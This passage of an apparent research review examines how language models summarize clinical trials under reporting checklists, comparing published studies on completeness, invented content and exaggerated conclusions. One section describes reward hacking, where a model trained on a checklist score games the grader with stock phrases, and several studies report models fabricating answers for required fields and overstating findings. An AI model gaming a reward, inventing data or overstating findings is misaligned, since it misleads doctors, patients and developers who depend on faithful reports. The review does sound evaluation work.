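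Authors also lack motivation to follow a checklist when ignoring it has no consequences. One author had never heard of an editor or reviewer questioning a claim to have met every item. Fuller, Pearson and colleagues (2015), in *What Affects Authors’ and Editors’ Use of Reporting Guidelines?*, interviewed an author who was more likely to comply when submitting to a prestigious journal, where they would get only "one crack at it". *Following the behaviour change wheel guide*, the thesis chapter on the workshops, warns that authors come to see unenforced threats as pointless administration.

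Honest reporting can also seem risky to researchers. Some feared that gaps in the checklist would make their study look flawed. Others admitted on the checklist, but not in the paper, that they had not randomized or blinded. Harwood and colleagues could not tell whether these researchers left this out of the paper to save space or to hide a weakness.

The review cannot show which of these causes matters most, because many of the comments came from optional boxes in surveys and the reviewers chose not to rank themes by frequency. The reviewers, all but one of whom are affiliated with the EQUATOR Network, argue that better guidance would solve problems that enforcement alone cannot. The randomized trials give more support to checking, though they don't rule out that clearer items would make checking easier.

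### Six predictions

Language models could repeat authors' reporting failures for two reasons. Models learn from published papers, so a model that imitates a typical abstract may omit the method of randomization even when none of the authors' reasons for omitting it apply. A model given a checklist also works under some of the same conditions as an author, such as vague items, a word limit and often nobody to check the result. The predictions concern the pattern of failures, so a model could make far fewer mistakes than authors do and still confirm them.

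1. Models will meet the easy presence items and miss the methodological ones, as authors do. In *Assessment of adherence to the CONSORT statement for quality of reports*, an audit of four leading medical journals, 82% of a balanced sample of 140 abstracts gave the primary result for each group. Only 30% described how the investigators generated the random sequence, and 9% described its concealment. A high total score offers little reassurance. In *The quality of reporting of RCTs*, which covers 23 trials on pain after surgery, the reports in the top quarter for overall completeness averaged one of three key methodological items. A fair test of models would count only items that the source text reports. The prediction is wrong if models carry over the methods of randomization and concealment about as often as the trial's objective.

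2. Naming a standard will do less than spelling out its items and checking the text. In the randomized trials, forms and reminders achieved little, while explaining items to students and sending authors specific requests achieved much more. Harwood also cites a comparison of journals in which abstracts improved only where editors actively enforced the checklist. Those abstracts reported 5.41 of nine items, 50% more than expected. Models may well defy this prediction, because a model can have learned the whole checklist in training, while many authors have never read the guidance. It fails if a prompt that merely says to follow CONSORT for Abstracts works as well as one that explains every item, or as well as sending drafts back with specific corrections.

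3. Declared compliance will exceed real compliance, just as authors in the *BMJ Open* pilot completed their forms and still left many items out of their manuscripts. This can happen without dishonesty. In a test of SQUIRE, authors reported using one item fully, but their texts often didn't match what its developers had meant. Declarations still carry some information, since authors at the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* who said they had used a guideline did adhere to it better. To test a model, a developer can ask it to fill in the checklist for its own summary and have an independent grader score the same items. The gap between declared and real compliance equals the number of false claims minus the number of false denials, divided by the number of items. If the gap is zero or negative, the prediction is wrong, however inaccurate the individual answers are.

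4. Models will meet items in form with content that is vague or wrong, as authors do when they write "double-blind" without saying who was blinded. In the audit of four leading journals, 38% of 271 abstracts used such a generic label and 21% described the blinding in detail. The habit persists. *Efficacy and safety of Xiangju capsules for allergic rhinitis*, a review from May 2026, found that 13 of 14 trial reports mentioned blinding without enough detail to judge it. A model that repeats "double-blind" from a source with no further detail is being faithful, so a test needs sources that contain the detail. If summaries that address an item then nearly always give its content precisely and correctly, the prediction fails.

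5. Complete summaries can still exaggerate, as the breast cancer abstract with spin did while matching the rewritten version's checklist score. Read literally, this needs only one example to be true. A more useful version is that adding presence items to a prompt makes summaries more complete without making their conclusions more cautious. There is some reason to doubt it, because a model that has just written out a confidence interval compatible with no effect may be less likely to go on to claim a benefit. The prediction would be refuted if such a prompt clearly reduced exaggeration, or if exaggeration almost vanished among complete summaries. The second result would take a large sample. Finding no exaggeration in 300 complete summaries would put the true rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

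6. When the score is rewarded, qualities missing from the checklist will decline. The human evidence for this is the thinnest, because authors have rarely faced a reward tied to their score. One SQUIRE user complained that following the guideline exactly produces an "unintelligible" document, and critical care journals with tight word limits described treatments less often after the abstract checklist appeared. At the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, reviewers did not find the manuscripts of authors who had used a guideline any clearer, which shows no gain but doesn't establish a decline. The test is to train a model on the checklist score alone and have readers compare summaries of equal length from before and after, without knowing which is which. If the score rises while readability, restraint and accuracy on unlisted points hold steady, the prediction is wrong.

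### What a model does not share with an author

Late use of the checklist and lack of time are hardly problems for a model, because it doesn't tire and a developer can supply the checklist with full explanations before it starts writing. Checking also takes much less work than it did at *BMJ Open*, because software can go through every item in every draft and request a new draft. Low compliance among human authors is therefore a poor guide to how well models could do. Summaries still have a word limit, and checking them still requires a grader that can tell a real answer from a stock phrase.

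A model also has no career to protect and gains nothing by hiding that a trial was unblinded, so an author's fear of exposing flaws has no direct counterpart. But training can create a comparable pressure. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains how by comparing the reward used to train an AI system to an employment or sales contract. Nobody can write a complete contract, which would specify what every action earns in every circumstance. An order for 100 pounds of peas, for example, doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Rewards have similar gaps. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets instead of finishing the race.

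Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note a limit to the comparison. People bring their own interests to a contract, while an AI system's goal comes from its designers, so in principle their interests are aligned. In practice the system optimizes the reward as written, and any difference between that reward and what the designers meant creates a conflict of interest. If the reward is a checklist score, that difference includes everything the checklist omits.

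People also use shared norms to fill gaps in their contracts. An author knows that an abstract has to be readable, although none of the 17 checklist items requires it. A model may have learned the same norm from its training data, but a reward based only on the checklist does nothing to preserve it.

Training applies this pressure far more intensively than a journal can. An author submits a few papers a year and seldom learns how a particular sentence affected the decision. In training, a grader may score many thousands of summaries, and every score adjusts the model. Suppose a stock phrase about good tolerability passes slightly more often than real figures on harms, and each round of training raises the odds of the phrase by 5%. After 100 rounds the odds are about 132 times as high (1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ 132), and a phrase that began in 1% of summaries appears in 57%. The numbers are invented, but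 they show how a small flaw in the grader can end up affecting most summaries. A model that only receives the checklist in its prompt is not under this pressure, so the sixth prediction applies only to training.

The last difference is that a trial's author knows how the trial was run, while a model summarizing the paper has only the paper's text. One team of researchers examined 56 trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a cancer research group. All 56 had adequately concealed the allocation, but only 42% of the papers reported it. A trial's author could have honestly added the missing sentence to one of the other papers, but a model that added it to a summary would have been inventing it, even though it was true.

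Some items make this worse because they cover events that may never have happened. Harwood notes that at the dental journal whose editor sent papers back until they complied, every report still omitted four items: changes to the methods, changes to the outcomes, interim analyses and early stopping. An author who changed nothing can say so, but a model summarizing a paper that mentions no changes cannot tell whether there were none or they went unreported.

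Even authors, who know the answers, feel pressured by such items. One researcher warned that strict wording could "force people to lie/mislead by asking a question they cannot answer". According to the thesis's *Intervention Components Table*, guidelines rarely explain what to write when an item was not done or does not apply. A model faces this problem whenever its source lacks an item, so using a checklist unchanged may lead models to invent more than authors did. Developers can test this by deleting a fact, such as the method of concealment, from a trial report and counting how often the model supplies one anyway, with and without a prompt instruction to write "not reported" when information is missing.

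The restriction to a source text also makes summaries easier to check. A grader needs only the summary and the source to tell whether the summary is faithful, whereas researchers who wanted to know whether Chinese trials were really randomized had to telephone the authors and trust their memories.

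## Experiments in which models summarize trials under a checklist

Two studies come closest to testing how well models summarize trials under a checklist. In 2023, researchers told two models to follow CONSORT for Abstracts by name, and the models' abstracts were much less complete than the original abstracts. In 2025, another team broke the checklist into graded items, and the model's rewrites scored almost twice as high as the originals. The itemized instructions may explain the better result, but the studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

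### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 told to follow CONSORT by name

In *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals?*, Hwang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) selected 62 randomized trials from ten leading journals, half of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*. They excluded trials published before September 2021 so that the trials would not be in the models' training data. They gave the May 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the full text of each trial, along with the journal's word limit and required headings. After confirming that ChatGPT was familiar with CONSORT for Abstracts, they told it to follow the checklist. They kept the prompt basic to see the models' strengths and weaknesses rather than find the best prompt.

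Two assessors scored each abstract on 18 items without knowing who or what had written it. An item earned its point only if it reflected the article fully and accurately, so an invented number scored the same as a missing one. The original abstracts averaged 11.89 points, GPT-3.5's 7.89 and GPT-4's 5.18. The table gives the percentage of abstracts that earned each point.

| Item | Original | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
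|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Objective | 69 | 90 | 60 |
| Primary outcome (methods) | 97 | 85 | 56 |
| "Randomized" in the title | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| Registration | 89 | 60 | 42 |
| Interventions | 85 | 58 | 31 |
| Eligibility | 76 | 55 | 18 |
| Blinding | 60 | 53 | 32 |
| Primary result for each group | 95 | 45 | 19 |
| Effect size and precision | 94 | 42 | 16 |
| Numbers randomized | 82 | 31 | 18 |
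| Funding | 58 | 31 | 29 |
| Trial design | 42 | 29 | 21 |
| Setting | 37 | 26 | 8 |
| Harms | 66 | 15 | 13 |
| Numbers analyzed | 52 | 3 | 3 |
| Method of randomization | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Allocation concealment | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Both models nearly always wrote an acceptable conclusion but usually left out the figures a reader would need to judge it.

Prediction 1 was that models would meet the easy items and miss the methodological ones. Hwang and colleagues did not record which items each article reported, but the original abstracts allow a rough test, because anything accurate in an abstract should also be in the article. At least 10 articles must have described the method of randomization, and GPT-3.5 reported it for at most one of them. It reported harms for at most 9 of the at least 41 articles that included them, and numbers analyzed for at most 2 of at least 32. By contrast, it stated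 the objective in 56 of its 62 abstracts. The prediction therefore holds for these two models, which are now mainly of historical interest.

The reasoning behind the prediction fits the results less well. If the models had imitated typical abstracts, they should have kept the primary results, which nearly all the original abstracts included. Hwang and colleagues suggest, however, that the models had learned from many less complete abstracts. Article length may also have contributed, since 43 of the articles were longer than 4,000 words and models of that time could handle far less text than current ones. GPT-3.5 scored 0.89 points lower on these longer articles, but the confidence interval (−2.18 to 0.40) includes zero.

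GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5, even though it is the newer model. Four of its abstracts described unrelated studies and scored zero, but leaving them out raises its average only to about 5.5, so they don't explain the gap. They do account for nearly all of its invented content. GPT-4 averaged 1.13 hallucinated items per abstract, or about 70 in total, but the researchers mention only three errors outside those four abstracts, each a mix-up of primary and secondary outcomes. GPT-3.5 made two errors in all 62 abstracts, one about the number of centers and one about how long the investigators followed the primary outcome.

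Prediction 4 was that models would nominally meet checklist items, but with vague or wrong content. Very little of the content was wrong, but much of it may have been vague. Hwang and colleagues observe that the models' abstracts often lacked the specific details needed to earn points, but their scoring doesn't distinguish vague statements from missing ones. Assessors apparently didn't mind the missing detail when they read for clarity. They judged the GPT-3.5 version the most readable for 28 of the 45 trials with complete ratings, and the original for 14.

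### GPT-4o with fourteen graded items

Abiola and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite all 651 surgical abstracts from their audit, described earlier. For the audit, they had turned the checklist into 14 items worth one, two or three points each, for a total of 25. A vague mention of blinding, for example, earns one of three points. Two experts and GPT-4o scored five abstracts with a draft of this rubric, and the researchers used the disagreements to tighten the definitions and the prompts. The rubric has no item for the conclusion, so an abstract with spin in its conclusion can get full marks.

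For each trial, GPT-4o then received the original abstract and text from the full report. It wrote one version of about 250 words and another of about 300, both under the headings Background, Methods, Results and Interpretation. Under the prompt, it had to include every checklist item that the source reported, leave out or phrase neutrally whatever the source lacked, and avoid inventing or inferring methods or results. GPT-4o then scored its own rewrites with the same rubric, quoting a passage as evidence for its scores. The process cost about 12 cents per abstract.

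The average score rose from 9.06 to 16.46 for the shorter version and 17.12 for the longer one. The table shows the average percentage of available points earned for each item.

| Item | Original | 250 words | 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Randomized" in the title | 23 | 92 | 91 |
| Objective | 71 | 88 | 89 |
| Primary outcome (methods) | 50 | 88 | 90 |
| Interventions | 65 | 87 | 89 |
| Participants | 51 | 86 | 88 |
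| Primary result | 62 | 81 | 82 |
| Harms | 37 | 80 | 84 |
| Registration | 24 | 62 | 62 |
| Numbers randomized | 37 | 61 | 67 |
| Randomization and concealment | 13 | 60 | 62 |
| Trial design | 26 | 51 | 55 |
| Numbers analyzed | 22 | 46 | 53 |
| Funding | 1 | 37 | 38 |
| Blinding | 11 | 29 | 32 |

The model achieved this with "250-word" abstracts that averaged 219 words, 43 fewer than the originals, and were slightly easier to read by a standard formula. If the scores are right, a tight word limit does not justify most of the omissions in the originals.

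Blinding and numbers analyzed still scored low, and the items ranked in broadly the same order as in audits of human authors. But the rubric gives zero for any item missing from an abstract, even if the trial report doesn't contain it either. Many surgical reports probably don't say who was blinded, so these scores can't show how much the model missed. The score for randomization and concealment rose by more than 46 percentage points, which suggests that a model will often carry over methodological details when the prompt asks for them specifically. This limits how far the GPT-3.5 result supports prediction 1.

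### How far to trust the higher scores

To validate the scoring, two experts scored 20 published abstracts and GPT-4o scored each of them three times. The experts agreed closely with each other (an intraclass correlation of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model's scores were similarly consistent across its three runs (0.91). Agreement between the model and the experts was lower, at 0.71 (95% CI 0.44 to 0.86) on a similar scale.

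However, the gain depends on the scores of the rewrites, and none of the 20 abstracts was a rewrite. GPT-4o might give higher scores to text it wrote itself to satisfy a nearly identical list. It also tended to be more lenient than the experts on two items in the five development abstracts. It gave credit for harms in three abstracts, while the experts gave it in one. For numbers analyzed, it gave partial credit to four abstracts that received none from the experts, though it graded the fifth more strictly than they did. Five abstracts are too few to correct the main results, but lenient grading could have produced part of the gain on both items.

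The paper is also inconsistent about what text GPT-4o was given. It generally describes the model as working from the full text, but one passage in the methods says that the pipeline used the original abstract and the report's introduction and methods sections. If that passage is correct, the model did not have the results section, and the 42-point rise in the score for harms would be hard to explain without lenient scoring, empty statements or invented content.

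Abiola and colleagues acknowledge their study's most important limits. Their rubric measured completeness, not correctness, so a high-scoring abstract "could still misrepresent a trial's findings". Experts looked at samples of the rewrites while the team was developing the method, but nobody checked the numbers in a large sample. The researchers also call for independent or purely human scoring to avoid the circularity of GPT-4o grading its own work.

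### Why the contrast does not isolate the effect of itemizing

Taken at face value, the results show that models wrote worse abstracts than the authors did when the prompt named the checklist, and better ones when the prompt spelled out its items. At least five differences besides the prompt could explain the gap.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Abiola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4o, used in 2025 |
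| Task | Write an abstract from the article | Rewrite an existing abstract with the report's help |
| Grader | People who did not know the source | The model that wrote the text |
| Credit | All or nothing, and only if accurate | Partial, for presence |
| Original abstracts | 66% of points | 36% of points |

Whether a model appears to succeed or fail can depend on the quality of the abstracts it is compared with. Abstracts in the best journals left the models little room for improvement, while the surgical abstracts left a great deal. Hwang and colleagues point out that abstracts from a broader range of journals typically score between 33% and 54%, so GPT-3.5, at 44%, might have matched ordinary authors. Conversely, GPT-4o's rewrites earned 66% to 68% of the available points, about the same share as the human-written abstracts in the earlier study, although the two studies' scales are not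 equivalent.

The task also matters, because a model that starts with the original abstract only has to add the missing items, whereas GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to find every item in a long article.

Neither team ran an experiment that isolated the effect of the prompt. Such an experiment would give one model the same trials under several sets of instructions, including one that did not mention a checklist. Assessors who did not know which instructions were used would then compare each summary with the source.

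### Other guidelines, named or spelled out

A few studies tested other standards, mostly on models that are now old. *Assessing the Reproducibility of the Structured Abstracts Generated by ChatGPT and Bard* named the journal in the prompt and checked whether the abstract followed that journal's format. ChatGPT's did in 34 of 60 cases. Bard, a Google chatbot, managed it in only 6 of 54, because it used the same four headings whatever the journal. Naming the journal did not ensure that either model would follow its rules, even for headings, which are about the easiest requirement to meet.

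A model that can explain a standard may still fail to meet it. In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) had GPT-4 write plain-language versions of 275 abstracts of Cochrane reviews on cancer treatments. When first asked, GPT-4 correctly explained the SMOG index, which estimates the years of education a reader needs. Its summaries had a median score of 8.2 when the researchers asked for a score of 6, and 8.7 when they asked in a new conversation only for simpler text. Both medians were far below the 13.1 of Cochrane's own plain-language summaries, but naming the target lowered the median by only 0.5.

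Šuto Pavičić and colleagues also checked whether each rewrite kept the original's conclusion about the treatment, such as positive, negative or inconclusive, and found no changes. This check would not catch a wrong number or a missing side effect.

General rules about format can make an abstract less informative. *Will ChatGPT-4 improve the quality of medical abstracts?* (Gravel, Dion and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 edited 24 abstracts that researchers planned to submit to a pediatric conference. The prompt specified five sections and a maximum length and asked for more clarity, but it listed no reporting items. On a scale from 0 to 100, the researchers rated their own versions 82 on average and GPT-4's versions 65. In GPT-4's versions, they found three major and ten minor factual errors, counting omissions as errors. GPT-4 dropped the confidence intervals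 from many abstracts and the primary outcome from some. Eighteen of the 24 researchers were uncomfortable submitting its version, mostly because important information was missing.

The researchers then used whatever they liked from GPT-4's edits and rated their final versions 90, but they were judging their own work and knew which version was which. Three co-investigators who didn't know which was which rated the final versions only 1.1 points higher than the originals. Some of that gain could have come from rereading the abstract a day later.

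A detailed prompt did better in a study of plain-language summaries. Cochrane has lengthy guidance for writing these, whereas only 5.1% of leading health journals give authors any written instructions, according to *ReLay* (2026). Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, turned Cochrane's guidance into a prompt and gave it to GPT-4o with the abstracts of 18 reviews. Two of the study's coauthors, both members of a Cochrane editorial group, scored GPT-4o's summaries and the published ones on ten criteria without knowing which were which.

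GPT-4o's summaries had a median score of 9, and the published ones had a median of 8. All of GPT-4o's summaries had a descriptive title, compared with 67% of the published ones, and 94% summarized the results sufficiently, compared with 61%. Both did worst on describing the limitations of the evidence, which GPT-4o did sufficiently in 64% of assessments and human authors in 36%. This again fits prediction 1, although these are summaries of reviews, not single trials.

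Human authors had the same guidance, so the study shows that a model can follow detailed guidance at least as well as people do. It doesn't show how GPT-4o would have done if the prompt had only named the guidance. The ten criteria don't cover whether a summary agrees with the review. The researchers say several early prompts led the model to invent content, leave things out or change the meaning, and that they revised the prompt until this stopped in their tests. A developer who skipped this work might get much worse summaries from an equally long list.

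Prediction 2, that naming a standard would be less effective than spelling out its items and checking the text, is plausible but unconfirmed. All these results are consistent with the part about spelling out items, but none of the experiments directly compares a prompt that names a reporting checklist with one that spells out its items. None tests whether sending drafts back with corrections improves on either prompt.

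### Abstracts by models from 2026

Newer models seem to omit fewer results. In April, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (*Confidence without consensus?*, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash write abstracts for 15 urology papers, including some randomized trials. The models saw the text of each paper without its abstract. Eight urologists rated these abstracts and the published ones without knowing who or what had written them. The average quality ratings on a five-point scale were 3.52 for the human authors, 3.50 for Gemini, 3.48 for Claude and 3.21 for GPT-5.5. Only GPT-5.5's ratings differed significantly from the human authors' ratings.

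GPT-5.5's abstracts contained an average of 66 numerical values, compared with 30 in the published abstracts, 36 in Claude's and 35 in Gemini's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had mostly omitted the numbers. But the researchers did not check the numbers against the papers or score the abstracts on CONSORT, so the count does not show whether the abstracts included the most important results. The additional numbers also did not make the abstracts better to read. Hack and colleagues suggest that so many figures may have seemed mechanical to the urologists, who agreed little with one another about quality.

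The prompt also required the models to write 230 to 250 words and do a final word count before answering, but 35 of the 45 abstracts were longer than 250 words. A program can detect that mistake immediately, while checking whether an abstract omits a harm requires the source text. If a recent model exceeds a limit it could check by counting, a developer should not assume that it has met every item on a checklist.

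*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* compares 69 abstracts by people, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and reports that the models scored higher, particularly on clarity and coherence. Its six criteria are general qualities like these, so it doesn't test compliance with a reporting checklist either.

### Required fields and invented answers

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested whether 13 models would invent information that a form asked for but the source lacked. He wrote 40 social media posts for the test rather than using medical texts. Each post showed the number of likes and replies but not what the replies said. He asked the models how people had reacted, which nobody could know from the post.

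Each model answered in three formats. In the first, it wrote a few sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in a form in JSON, a data format with named fields, and could enter "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty. The third format required an answer in every field, including a choice from a fixed list of sentiments. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained an invented reaction.

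| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53 times) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused all 40 times) |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100 | 60–100 | 100 |

The effect of the format was clearest in GPT-5.5, which almost never invented a reaction when it could report that it had no evidence, but always invented one when that option was missing. Claude Sonnet invented reactions in every format, so the form was not the cause. Most of the open-weight models, which are smaller, did no better when they could report insufficient evidence. Five of them also ran with software that allowed only valid entries, including "insufficient evidence", but none ever chose that entry in the three fields that described the replies.

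Telling models not to invent information was not enough either. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models, although Usman tested each model only ten times.

Usman repeated the experiment with 20 customer support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 chose a sentiment for the customer every time the form required one, from a list that had no option for missing information. It never invented the required quotation, and wrote in the text field that none was available. None of the three Claude models invented anything about the customer. When Usman supplied the transcripts, all four models filled in every field correctly, so those that had refused were not simply being overcautious.

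A CONSORT template could easily have the same flaw. If the field for blinding offers only "open-label", "single-blind" and "double-blind", none of the options is accurate when the source doesn't mention blinding. Adding "not reported" is easy and would probably be enough for GPT-5.5, but a developer using a smaller model would have to test whether it ever chooses that option.

The experiment is limited evidence about trial summaries. Guessing a crowd's mood from its likes is a less serious error than inventing a randomization method, and the different results for posts and tickets show that a model's honesty in one domain may not carry over to another. Usman expects medical records to produce the same behavior but did not test them.

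A summary can be unfaithful even when the model has no form to fill in. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 200 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public trial register, for doctors, patients and insurers. The prompts told the models to write prose, use only information in the record and acknowledge missing data. One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The average was 2.73 for statistical claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy, but only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. Williams gives the example of a sentence that explains how a drug works when the record doesn't. Such a sentence may well be true, and a more lenient annotator might have accepted it. The study didn't test prompts without the instructions about outside information and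 missing data, so those instructions may have helped even though they didn't solve the problem.

Research on data extraction also shows that a completed form can contain wrong or redundant information. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that filled in more than 97% of forms with the correct structure still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong. In *HUGO-CS* (2026), a project to extract data from materials science papers, a model often filled certain fields by repeating information from elsewhere in the form, while people more often left them empty. If a model did this with a checklist, it would earn points without telling the reader anything new.

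Asking for items one at a time can also keep a model closer to its source. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that writes medical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients, using a separate query for each section. Its developers think this design probably made the model invent less, and both their analysis and the competition organizers' suggest the same. So requiring an answer for every item seems riskier than dividing the task into items.

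Prediction 4 has good support when a form requires an answer, at least outside medicine. The evidence is mixed for prose summaries of trials. GPT-3.5 wrote almost nothing false, while Williams found that unsupported claims were the most serious fault in summaries by newer models. The two studies used different definitions, and if GPT-3.5 had added a fact about how a drug works, that would not necessarily have lowered its score on any of the 18 CONSORT items.

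## Experiments on exaggeration in model summaries

The checklist experiments hardly tested the claims in the models' conclusions, because the graders either gave nearly every conclusion its point or did not score conclusions at all. Other researchers have studied exaggeration directly, measuring either how often a model's claims are broader than its source's or how a model responds when the source already contains spin.

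### Claims broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with their sources. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from general science journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full reports of clinical studies. The full reports accounted for 600 of the summaries.

The researchers classed a text as generalized if its claims about results had at least one of three markers: a generic claim about a whole category, the present tense, or a recommendation. For example, according to the abstract of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, two weekly doses were better than placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary generated by LLaMA 3.3, a Meta model, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the comparison with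 placebo and the 26-week period.

Overall, the odds that a summary was generalized were twice the odds for the original abstracts. Almost all of the increase came from the medical abstracts, of which only 20 out of 100 were already generalized. The models had little to broaden in the abstracts from science journals, because 88 of those 100 were already generalized.

Experts had already summarized the 100 full reports for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries were significantly more generalized than the reports, but the experts' summaries were not. The odds of being generalized were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% CI 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio can make a difference sound larger than it is. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, a ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries were, which is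 less than three times the experts' rate.

The figure also covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, with odds ratios ranging from about 2 for one set of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries to 29 for DeepSeek's. The comparison included no Claude models, whose summaries were the closest to their sources in the rest of the study. *Journal Watch* is also a high standard, and Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that university press offices would exaggerate more.

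### Asking for accuracy

Six of the models summarized the medical abstracts under three different prompts. The first asked only for a summary. The second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, a phrase that had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third included the instruction "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows the percentage of summaries that were generalized. Of the original abstracts, 20% were generalized.

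| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Overall, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized summary compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% CI 1.11 to 3.26). Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced fewer generalized summaries with the accuracy prompt, but the difference was seven summaries and may be due to chance. DeepSeek accounts for more than half of the increase among the other five models, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which models the researchers tested.

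Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have backfired, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they haven't tested this. The prompt may also have produced longer summaries, which give markers more sentences to appear in, and the analysis did not adjust for length. Or the prompt may have given the models nothing to check, since "Dulaglutide is effective" does not look inaccurate to a reader who has not been told that scope counts.

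The other four models received only the plain request, and their rates were 19% for Claude 2, 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 41% for ChatGPT-4.5 and 51% for LLaMA 2. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 among the models that overgeneralize and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among those that don't, although their counts differ by only one summary. The newer models mostly did worse than the older ones. The researchers tentatively suggest this is because people who rate answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

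### Whether a broader sentence is an error

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects that the study measures changes in wording but has no way to identify which changes are unwarranted. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious, that authors go much further in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means.

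Some of the study's examples support him. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that the results suggest coffee "does not significantly increase" them. That change of tense counts as much as the dulaglutide summary, though the change would mislead few readers.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that a generalization can be warranted and can make research easier to understand. But they did not try to judge which generalizations were warranted, and used the source text as their standard. They consider any broadening a fault because someone who asks only for a summary has not asked the model to extend the findings.

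The reply is convincing for trial summaries, because a doctor who wants to know what a trial found should be able to tell the investigators' claims from the model's. But it doesn't show that every marker is equally serious. A checklist item on whether the summary keeps the trial's population, comparison and duration would flag the dulaglutide sentence but not the coffee sentence.

There is also evidence that such wording affects readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 432 people one-sentence research conclusions in different forms. Participants rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generic ones on a five-point scale of how widely a finding applies. Laypeople interpreted generic claims more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, so an expert may not notice how broadly a patient will read a sentence.

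The researchers put the same questions to two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and both rated the generic claims as even more widely applicable than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a significant result with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the plain generic form 52% of the time, compared with 6% of the human participants. One reason it gave was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did.

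Grawitch's premise that abstracts are cautious is also questionable. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used one model to judge how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model judged the statement in the abstract to be stronger than the one in the discussion section. A summary based only on an abstract may therefore rely on an overconfident text.

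### Certainty in newer models

Grawitch also tried the study's three prompts on two later models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did not reliably see the same generalizations. But he used only one article and calls the test anecdotal.

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models for a related fault on a larger scale. They had five models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the rewrite presented it as the cause.

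When the models merely paraphrased scientific findings, 38% to 64% of their sentences expressed a different degree of certainty than the originals. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. The changes can also accumulate. Claude had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

How often the models changed the certainty of a finding depended heavily on the type of text requested. When the prompt asked for a sentence in the style of *The New York Times*, Claude and Gemini changed the certainty of about 75% of the scientific findings, partly because they wrote that scientists had "discovered" things. Simplifying radiology sentences for patients changed the certainty of only 13% to 27% of them. A developer who specifies a lively style may therefore undo a request for caution.

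These percentages depend on a model's judgment of something people often disagree about. The model's judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did, so the general tendency is more trustworthy than the exact figures.

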